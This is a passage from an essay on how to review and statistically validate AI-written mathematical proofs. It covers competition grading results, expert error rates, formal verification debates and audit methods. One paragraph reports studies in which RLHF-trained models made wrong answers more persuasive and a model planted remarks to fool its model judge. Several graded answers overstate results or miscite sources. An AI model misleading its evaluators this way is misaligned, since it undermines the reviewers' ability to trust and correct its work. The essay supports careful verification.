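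The four grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as passes. If an answer contained an error, the editors asked whether the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the error was minor.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
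| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 answers, 17 (44%) passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. The ranking of the systems is less certain, because ProofCouncil led ChatGPT by one answer and returned nothing for one problem due to server errors. The Princeton team also reported a fault that had corrupted parts of its run.

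ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, impressed the referees most. It used a different approach from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. No system made substantial progress on Guth's problem.

An answer could pass without being fit to publish. The editors had told referees that a correct and comprehensible answer should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil's answer to a problem about Möbius bands passed, although parts of it followed an uncited published paper by Richard Schwartz line by line, down to the labels. Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this immediately.

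An answer could pass review and still leave part of the problem open. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that result, but it proved the inequality for every p of the form 1/k and for most of the form 2/k, where k is a whole number. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees considered the mathematics correct and recommended minor revisions, so the seven of ten problems that AI is said to have "solved" include one that is still partly open.

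The failed answers typically covered routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest one, often with a reference to "standard arguments". ChatGPT claimed a complete proof for Problem 5, but at the key point it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, which allows exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. A referee can save time by working out where the difficulty should lie and reading that part first. Before the test, First Proof's contributors had written statements about each problem's novelty and difficulty, which would help with this.

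Referees disagreed noticeably about two answers, both from ProofCouncil. Both referees of its answer to Problem 1 thought the mathematics was right, but one recommended minor revisions and the other called the answer essentially flawless. Its answer to Problem 8 presented a crucial claim as an established fact and cited two papers, one of which proves only a special case while the other is irrelevant. Everyone agreed that this left a gap, but the referees disagreed about how hard it would be to fill. They thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They debated whether the answer needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it.

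Answers to a truly open problem would be harder to review. The First Proof referees could compare the answers with a human solution, and they knew that a solution of at most eight pages existed.

First Proof's earlier round, in February, was much looser. Anyone could take part, participants ran their own systems, and nobody formally graded the answers. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, estimated that around six to eight of the ten problems were solved, according to Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. The similar totals are therefore a poor measure of progress between the rounds. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a later system passed all ten of the June problems, but the result is self-reported, and the solutions had been public since 10 June.

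### How often experts are wrong

First Proof had no way to measure how many errors its referees missed. Researchers at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University measured this for a different task, checking claims in AI-written research reports (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *DeepFact*). They recruited specialists with doctoral-level training, who each checked reports on questions from a field in which they had published. Among the claims, the researchers hid 143 whose status they already knew, including 120 they had altered to make them false or unsupported.

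The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, less than the 84% they would have scored by rejecting every claim. They made 56 mistakes, and at most 23 of those could have been rejections of sound claims, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 altered claims. They had reported high confidence in their verdicts.

When an AI fact-checker disagreed with the specialists, the researchers then showed them its verdict and evidence and asked which side had the better case. After one round, accuracy rose to 80.4%, higher than either the specialists (60.8%) or the fact-checker (about 73%) had achieved alone. Two more rounds with stronger fact-checkers raised it to 85.3% and then 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains that experts working from scratch have to find and interpret all the evidence themselves, whereas an auditor can concentrate on comparing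 two cases. Some of the gain may also have come from looking at the same claims again.

In the first round, the specialists corrected 32 of the 40 mistakes they had made where the fact-checker was right, but none of the 16 where it was also wrong. Where they had been right and the fact-checker wrong, they switched to its verdict in 4 of 23 cases. A reviewer should therefore write down her own verdict before reading a model's, and should not assume a verdict is correct because the two agree.

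Models can also learn to be persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval could make its wrong answers more convincing to people with limited time, without making the model better at the task. In a later experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model similarly learned to plant remarks that fooled its judge, which was a model rather than a human. Neither study used research-level proofs, but Fields Medalist Martin Hairer told Johnson that it takes "quite a lot of effort" to convince yourself that an AI-written proof is right, and that models somehow don't write "in an honest way".

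### Two reviews that succeeded

In May 2026, OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which says, roughly, that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart grows hardly faster than the number of points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI released the result together with comments from specialists, who called the method "clever" and "elegant". The shorter, human-checked version mentioned earlier appeared in a companion paper by nine mathematicians, so anyone who doubted the result could read an argument that named experts had understood and were prepared to defend.

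OpenAI sent its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists to five experts for review, with the physicist David Gross as chair. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the Millennium Prize problem that the result belongs to. The proof came as Lean code and a written version, which is 1,147 pages long according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

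Nine people could rewrite the unit-distance argument, but the Yang-Mills proof was far too long for that to be a practical first step. Since Lean could check the proof, the committee concentrated on establishing what had been proved. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a series of public statements, explains that the experts were comparing the formal definitions and problem statements with the standard ones, and the Lean code with the written proof.

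Expert review found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. The experts accepted the proof but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

Mathematicians objected that the committee kept the material private while reviewing it. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay because it lets experts publish a result with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they accepted that the people who apply such a policy should not set it. They released everything else OpenAI had sent them, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided that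 people who pass the material on keep the labels.

### Does anyone have to understand the proof?

Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether to accept a proof that nobody understands. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using its proof. In their attack on OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton make three objections to replacing this process with Lean.

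Their first objection is that somebody has to check the definitions. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler stated that a solid with flat faces, V corners, E edges and F faces always satisfies V − E + F = 2. The formula fails for a picture frame, where the total is 0, and for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, where it is 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they worked out which solids the formula covers.

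Secondly, somebody has to check the proof checker itself, which depends on a compiler and an operating system as well as its kernel. Because later proofs build on earlier ones, one undetected fault in a shared library could undermine many results. Thirdly, DeMillo and Lipton see almost no use in a proof that people can't read, because readers can't learn a technique from it and apply it elsewhere. They think such a proof conveys only whether it has been verified.

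De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proof differs from other evidence because anyone with enough training can, in principle, go through it and be convinced without taking another person's word for it. They argue that this requires a proof to be intelligible and shareable. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis only because Lean accepted its proof does not grasp why it is true.

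*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* takes the opposing view that once people have fixed a statement and its assumptions, a proof assistant's kernel can establish whether a proof is valid, and no referee needs to repeat that work. People are still needed to choose the right statement beforehand and to understand afterwards why it is true. The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable example because Mathlib's contributors wrote the formal statement years before the proof existed. Anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check, whereas most people who cite a refereed theorem rely on a few referees whose reports they never see.

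The opposing case is stronger on the question of truth. DeMillo and Lipton's first two objections describe real risks, and the Yang–Mills committee found an example of the first. But reviewers can deal with both risks by reading the statement and using several independent kernels. The history of Euler's formula also shows how long human readers can take to notice a bad definition, though DeMillo and Lipton could reply that human argument eventually corrected it.

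Their third objection concerns a proof's value. A theorem may be true even if nobody learns anything from its proof, and knowing that it is true can be useful. DeMillo and Lipton give this little weight, because a theorem that assumes a conjecture is valid as a conditional statement whether or not the conjecture is true. However, someone who wants to rely on Miller's test for prime numbers has good reason to care about removing that condition.

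According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), a formal certificate settles whether a statement is true, but the statement becomes part of mathematics only when mathematicians accept it. The essay quotes Terence Tao, who doesn't believe that human referees "can be removed from the publication process". A proof can become easier to understand after its release. Five days after Levent Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a rewritten version had cut it from 17.4 million lines to about 113,000, which is still too long to read casually.

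### Too few reviewers

ChatGPT's answers in First Proof cost about $12 each to produce, and each needed two or three specialists to review it. If all thirty referees worked both days, each of the 39 answers took about a day and a half of expert time, though none was longer than 12 pages. At that rate, reviewing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert time, and each manuscript would need specialists in its field. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of them.

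Conferences have the same difficulty. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new restrictions. STOC introduced the restrictions, but the public list in November 2026 still showed 1,665 submissions. Even if only one committee member reads each paper, that is about 17 papers for each of the 99 members. Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

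STOC now limits authors to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. The organisers want authors to stand behind their work. Because the submissions are public, reviewers can also use language models without breaching confidentiality.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. AI may help with the slides, but an author has to give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

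The video is indirect evidence that a proof is correct. A person who understands a proof is more likely to have noticed its mistakes and can answer questions about it. But a good speaker can give a clear talk about a false theorem, and the rule allows reviewers to reject a correct proof that its authors can't explain. STOC accepts this risk partly because it aims to bring researchers together to learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions can't help them much. The organisers describe all these rules as experiments.

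The American Mathematical Society accepts any reasonable abstract for a short talk at its meetings, without certifying that the result is correct. DeMillo and Lipton propose something similar for AI companies. A company could choose one theorem and send someone to explain it and take questions from the audience. The company would do the initial work, but a few minutes of questions would rarely uncover a subtle error.

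A reviewer can also ask for a formal proof before reading the paper. Hiroki Fukui, a psychiatrist, describes such a case in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. He submitted a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The journal's reviewer declined to look for a mistake, explaining that claimed proofs of this result almost always contain a subtle one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer suggested that Fukui formalise the argument in Lean with the help of AI agents. Fukui had never written any Lean, but after several months he reached the last step and found that it depended on a claim his paper had not proved.

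## Measuring and combining checks without an answer key

A validator's precision depends on its recall, its false-pass rate and the base rate. Nobody can measure these directly without an answer key, but a reviewer can estimate them by testing the validator on questions with known answers, by planting errors in good answers, or by having experts check a random sample of answers to the open questions.

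### Questions with known answers

A validator's error rates on a surrogate set carry over to open questions only if its rate of accepting correct answers and its rate of accepting wrong ones are the same on both. These rates can change when the questions are harder. According to *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), leading models correctly judge more than 90% of the proofs in one benchmark. But GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 proofs (15%) of two hard olympiad problems, even though all 48 had critical errors. A weaker model had written the proofs, which should have made the errors easier to find.

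A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject and on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge other models' exam answers. On Gemma 3's answers, the judge's recall exceeded its false-pass rate by 40 percentage points in mathematics but only 9 in biology, where it was barely better than guessing. On Qwen 2.5's biology answers, the gap was 38 points. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct both models' biology scores, the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence.

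Length can have a similar effect. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that assessed AI agents' work on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

A simple calculation sometimes shows that the rates have not carried over. If a validator accepts a share a of all candidates, then a = pr + (1 − p)f, and therefore

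base rate = (a − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. With the surrogate rates of UQ's best validator, it gives an impossible base rate of about −4%, so those rates evidently didn't hold on the open questions. But a plausible result doesn't prove that the rates are right. For example, if a validator with 80% recall accepts 11.4% of candidates, the estimated base rate is 2% when the false-positive rate f is 10%, but 0.6% when f is 11%.

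Problems that someone has solved but not published, like First Proof's, make a better surrogate set because no model can have learned the solutions. They still differ from open problems because someone was able to solve them, and there are few of them. First Proof's referees failed 22 answers in the second round, and a validator that rejected all 22 might still pass up to 13% of similar wrong answers. Once the solutions are public, later models may train on them, so the set has to be replaced.

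### Planted errors

A tester can also start from a correct answer and add errors to it. Ospanov and colleagues picked a target mark for each olympiad solution and introduced errors that would lower its score to that mark under the marking scheme. They also had a model do this, criticising and revising its work until the errors fitted the target. When experts graded 50 of the model's versions, 83% of the marks were within one point of the target.

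The tester knows where the planted error is, so she can see whether the judge found it or rejected the answer for some other reason. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests research claims this way, therefore counts detected faults separately from correct verdicts. It also includes undamaged controls, because a judge that objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The detection rate for planted errors applies to real ones only if the two are about equally hard to notice. *EngTrace* (2025) planted one defect in each of 120 sound engineering answers. Half were changes to a single digit and half were conceptual, such as a misstated formula. Four model judges flagged at most about a third of the conceptual defects, and the automatic checks flagged none. A test that used only wrong digits would have missed this weakness.

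Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, since the rest of the answer is still sound. A wrong answer to an open problem often fails at the hardest step, where the judge is also least likely to know what a correct argument looks like. A tester can get errors that are more natural by asking models to prove something false. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of whether models will claim to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. Any such proof must contain a mistake, so a reviewer could give these proofs to her validator and count every pass as a false pass, without asking an expert to find the error. The refutations have to be recent, or the validator may reject a proof because the statement is already known to be false, without finding the mistake. The test does not measure recall, because it includes no correct proofs.

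### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to have experts check some of the answers that the validator has actually judged. If a share e of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the usual upper limit at 95% confidence.

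| Answers audited, with no errors found | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For samples of 30 or more, 3/n is a good approximation. If the experts find one error in 60, the limit rises to about 8%.

These limits assume that the experts miss nothing, but Amazon's test of specialists showed that they can miss a lot. If they catch only 80% of errors and find none in a sample of 60, the upper limit on the error rate is about 6%. The sample must also be random, because the answers that experts can settle quickly may be wrong more or less often than the rest.

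Experts must also audit some rejected answers to estimate a validator's recall, the share of correct answers it accepts. Suppose a validator accepts 114 of 1,000 answers, and experts find that 16 of the 114 are correct. Its recall is 80% if the 886 rejected answers include four correct ones, but only 27% if they include 43. Finding no correct answers in an audit of 60 rejected ones would not rule out 43. Nie and colleagues had people check answers to their open questions mostly after the validator had passed them, so its recall on those questions is unknown.

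The audit can sample the two groups at different rates. Ameur and colleagues recommend sampling most heavily where correctness is hardest to predict and recording each answer's chance of selection. An answer with a one-in-ten chance of selection then counts as ten answers. In the example with four correct answers among the rejected, about 40% of the expert reading should go to the accepted group, although it holds only 11% of the candidates. This split estimates the overall base rate as precisely as spreading twice as many readings evenly across the candidates would.

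Ameur and colleagues simulated a comparison of four AI agents. When they corrected the judge's scores with fixed error rates, the average error in an agent's success rate was as high as 24.5 points, and the ranking of the agents was wrong in all 250 runs. With random audits, the average error was less than 0.3 points for every agent.

A reviewer should set the size of the audit before starting. If she recalculates the result after every answer and stops when it looks good, chance is more likely to have inflated the result. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, an ordinary 95% interval was recalculated after every item, and it contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the runs.

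They describe an alternative that lets her stop at any time. For every possible success rate, the method tracks the total of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the rate is wrong. If the rate is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method discards any rate whose gambler reaches 20. In 99.5% of the runs, the method never discarded the true rate, but the range of remaining rates was wider than the ordinary interval.

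### A few expert labels and many model verdicts

Experts may be able to read 200 answers while a model judges 10,000. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by using the experts' sample to correct the model's average:

share correct = judge's pass rate on the unread answers − (judge's pass rate on the sample − experts' pass rate on the sample)

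Suppose the judge passes 55% of the unread answers. In the sample of 200, it passes 56% and the experts pass 50%. The judge's pass rate is six points too high, so the corrected estimate is 49%. If the judge disagreed with the experts on 20 of the 200 answers, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, compared with 6.9 points from the experts' grades alone.

The sample must be drawn at random from the same pool as the unread answers, and the judge must not have been trained or adjusted on it. A poor judge makes the method's estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that the method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

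A model judge is much less useful when correct answers are rare. If 2% of answers are correct, a judge with 80% recall and a 10% false-pass rate wrongly passes about six answers for every correct one it passes. Correcting for these false passes adds so much noise that the margin of error is about twice what the experts' sample alone would give. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are unhelpful. In this example, the judge would then help about as much as 10% more expert labels. For open problems, a model judge is therefore more useful for choosing which answers to audit than for replacing the audits.

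The result is also an estimate for the whole pool. It doesn't show which of the unread answers are correct.

### What disagreement reveals

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. One of their examples was a group of anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Applied to validators, the method starts by provisionally treating the majority verdict on each candidate as true and calculating how often each validator disagrees with it. It then recalculates how likely each candidate is to be correct, giving more weight to validators that seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

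This works if the validators' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Two validators then agree more often than chance only because both respond to correctness, and the covariance of their verdicts is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − f₁)(r₂ − f₂)

With two validators there are five unknowns (two recalls, two false-pass rates and the base rate), but the verdicts give only three independent frequencies. With three validators there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns.

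In an example from Walter and Irwig (1988), *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The method estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. But the standard errors of those miss rates were 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few men had the condition. If 2% of a thousand candidate answers were correct, there would be only 20 correct answers from which to estimate how often a check misses one, compared with about 90 cases among the workers.

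Shared mistakes do more damage, because the method treats any extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose only 2% of candidates are correct, but three validators always give the same verdict and accept 11.4% of all candidates. The method will estimate a base rate of 11.4% and an error rate of zero for each validator.

Real judges are less extreme, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that the method also fails because of their shared errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 language questions and were wrong on 29 of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 points lower than independent voting would have achieved. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of that shortfall, even when the researchers supplied the correct answers.

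Adding a fourth validator gives more observed frequencies than the model has parameters to estimate, and the extra frequencies can reveal a poor fit, although Walter and Irwig warn that tests of fit often miss it. Statisticians have also developed versions of the model that allow for correlated errors. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) recommend these versions even when it is unclear whether errors are correlated, because they lost little precision in simulations. The user still has to specify which tests might fail together, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises deciding this beforehand, based on how the tests work.

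The method also assumes that answers fall into distinct classes. *AGORA* (2026) proves that if quality instead varies continuously, some error remains no matter how many items the validators rate.

### Three checks on a thousand answers

Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are correct, and a reviewer has three checks that each pass 80% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. If she accepts only candidates that pass all three and the checks' errors are independent, a correct candidate gets through with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and a wrong one with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%.

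| Rule and pattern of errors | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| All three, independent errors | 10.2 | 1.0 | 91% |
| All three, but 1% of wrong answers always fool them all | 10.2 | 10.5 | 49% |
| All three, identical verdicts | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Any two of three, independent errors | 17.9 | 27.4 | 40% |

In the third row, each check still has a false-pass rate of 10%, and the only change is that about ten wrong answers have a feature that none of the checks can detect. This cuts precision from 91% to 49%. Measuring each check separately would show no difference between the second, third and fourth rows. Telling these rows apart requires testing the checks together on the same wrong answers.

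A second check is useful if it rejects many of the wrong answers that passed the first. Imagine that a model judge passes 20 of 200 wrong answers. A second judge from another company passes only 16 of the 200, but 15 of those also passed the first judge, so adding it removes only five of the 20. Someone who only looks up citations passes 120 of the 200 but removes 12 of the 20, because the first judge cannot open the sources. The citation check is therefore a much better addition than the second judge, even though it is much worse by itself.

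Without such a test set, the reviewer can list the ways this answer could be wrong and identify which check would detect each error. Calculating small cases can expose a false theorem without anyone having to follow the proof, and a specialist who reads only the statement may notice that it answers a different question from the one asked. Checks are most likely to fail together when they use the same information or models trained on much the same text.

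### What to do first and when to stop

When a failed check ends the review, the order of the checks affects the cost but not which candidates pass. Suppose check A costs $1 and rejects 30% of candidates, while check B costs $50 and rejects 90%. Running A first costs $1 + 0.7 × $50 = $36 per candidate on average, and running B first costs $50.10. In general, the next check should be the one with the lowest ratio of cost to rejection rate, with the rejection rate measured among candidates that passed the earlier checks.

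For most candidate answers, that suggests an order like this:

1. Write down the exact question and search for an earlier answer.
2. Run any available program, such as one that tests a certificate, tries small cases or compiles a formal proof. If the answer is a certificate that settles the whole question, a pass on a trusted checker can end the review of its correctness.
3. Open the sources cited at the most important steps.
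4. Ask a strong model for specific errors, and confirm any serious one before rejecting the answer.
5. Add a check of a different kind for whatever could still be wrong, such as formalising the hardest lemma.
6. Ask a specialist to read what is left, starting with the hardest part.
7. For an empirical claim, repeat the key measurement or run a new experiment.

A confirmed error in an essential step ends the review of that version, though the author may repair the error. If the answer keeps passing, the reviewer can stop when the next check would take more time than it would save on average. Suppose she thinks there is a 9% chance that a proof is wrong, and that announcing a wrong proof would waste 200 hours of other people's time. A ten-hour check that finds 80% of errors would save 0.09 × 0.8 × 200, or about 14 hours on average, so it is worth doing. If the proof passes, and the check never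 rejects a correct proof, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 2%. A second ten-hour check that finds 80% of the remaining errors would save only about three hours on average, so she can stop.

These figures are guesses, and the 80% has to refer to the errors that the earlier checks missed. If a mistake would do much more harm, as it would if engineers planned to rely on the result, the same calculation would justify more checking. If she runs out of time or money while the next check is still worth doing, she should leave the answer unresolved and record how far she got.

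### Recording what was checked

A record of the review lets the next person continue without starting again. It should include anything the answer depends on. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. A reader who checked only one of those two might have found every step correct.

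The entries below are for an imaginary proof that no distinct covering system has only odd moduli.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Finite systems with distinct odd moduli, all greater than 1; wording compared with the original paper |
| Origin of the answer | Model and version; best of 40 attempts; revised twice after a model judge's comments |
| Earlier work | Journals, preprints and two forums searched on 2 December 2026; nothing found |
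| Read by a person | Lemmas 1 to 5, every line, by a named number theorist |
| Checked by a program | Lemma 6 in Lean, with the version and axioms listed; the same number theorist compared the formal statement with the paper |
| Objections | A judge disputed Lemma 3; the number theorist found the objection mistaken and gave reasons |
| Error rates | The judge passed 6 of 40 wrong proofs in the same field; the number theorist's error rate is unknown |
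| Depends on | An unrefereed preprint, used in Lemma 2 |
| Not checked | The final section, and the preprint's own proof |
| Decision | Send to a second specialist; do not announce |

Because the judge's comments guided the revisions, its final approval adds little evidence that the answer is correct. The entry for what nobody checked needs to be as specific as the others, since "partly verified" would leave the second specialist to find out which parts were checked. If the preprint is withdrawn, anyone with this record can see that Lemma 2 needs a new proof.
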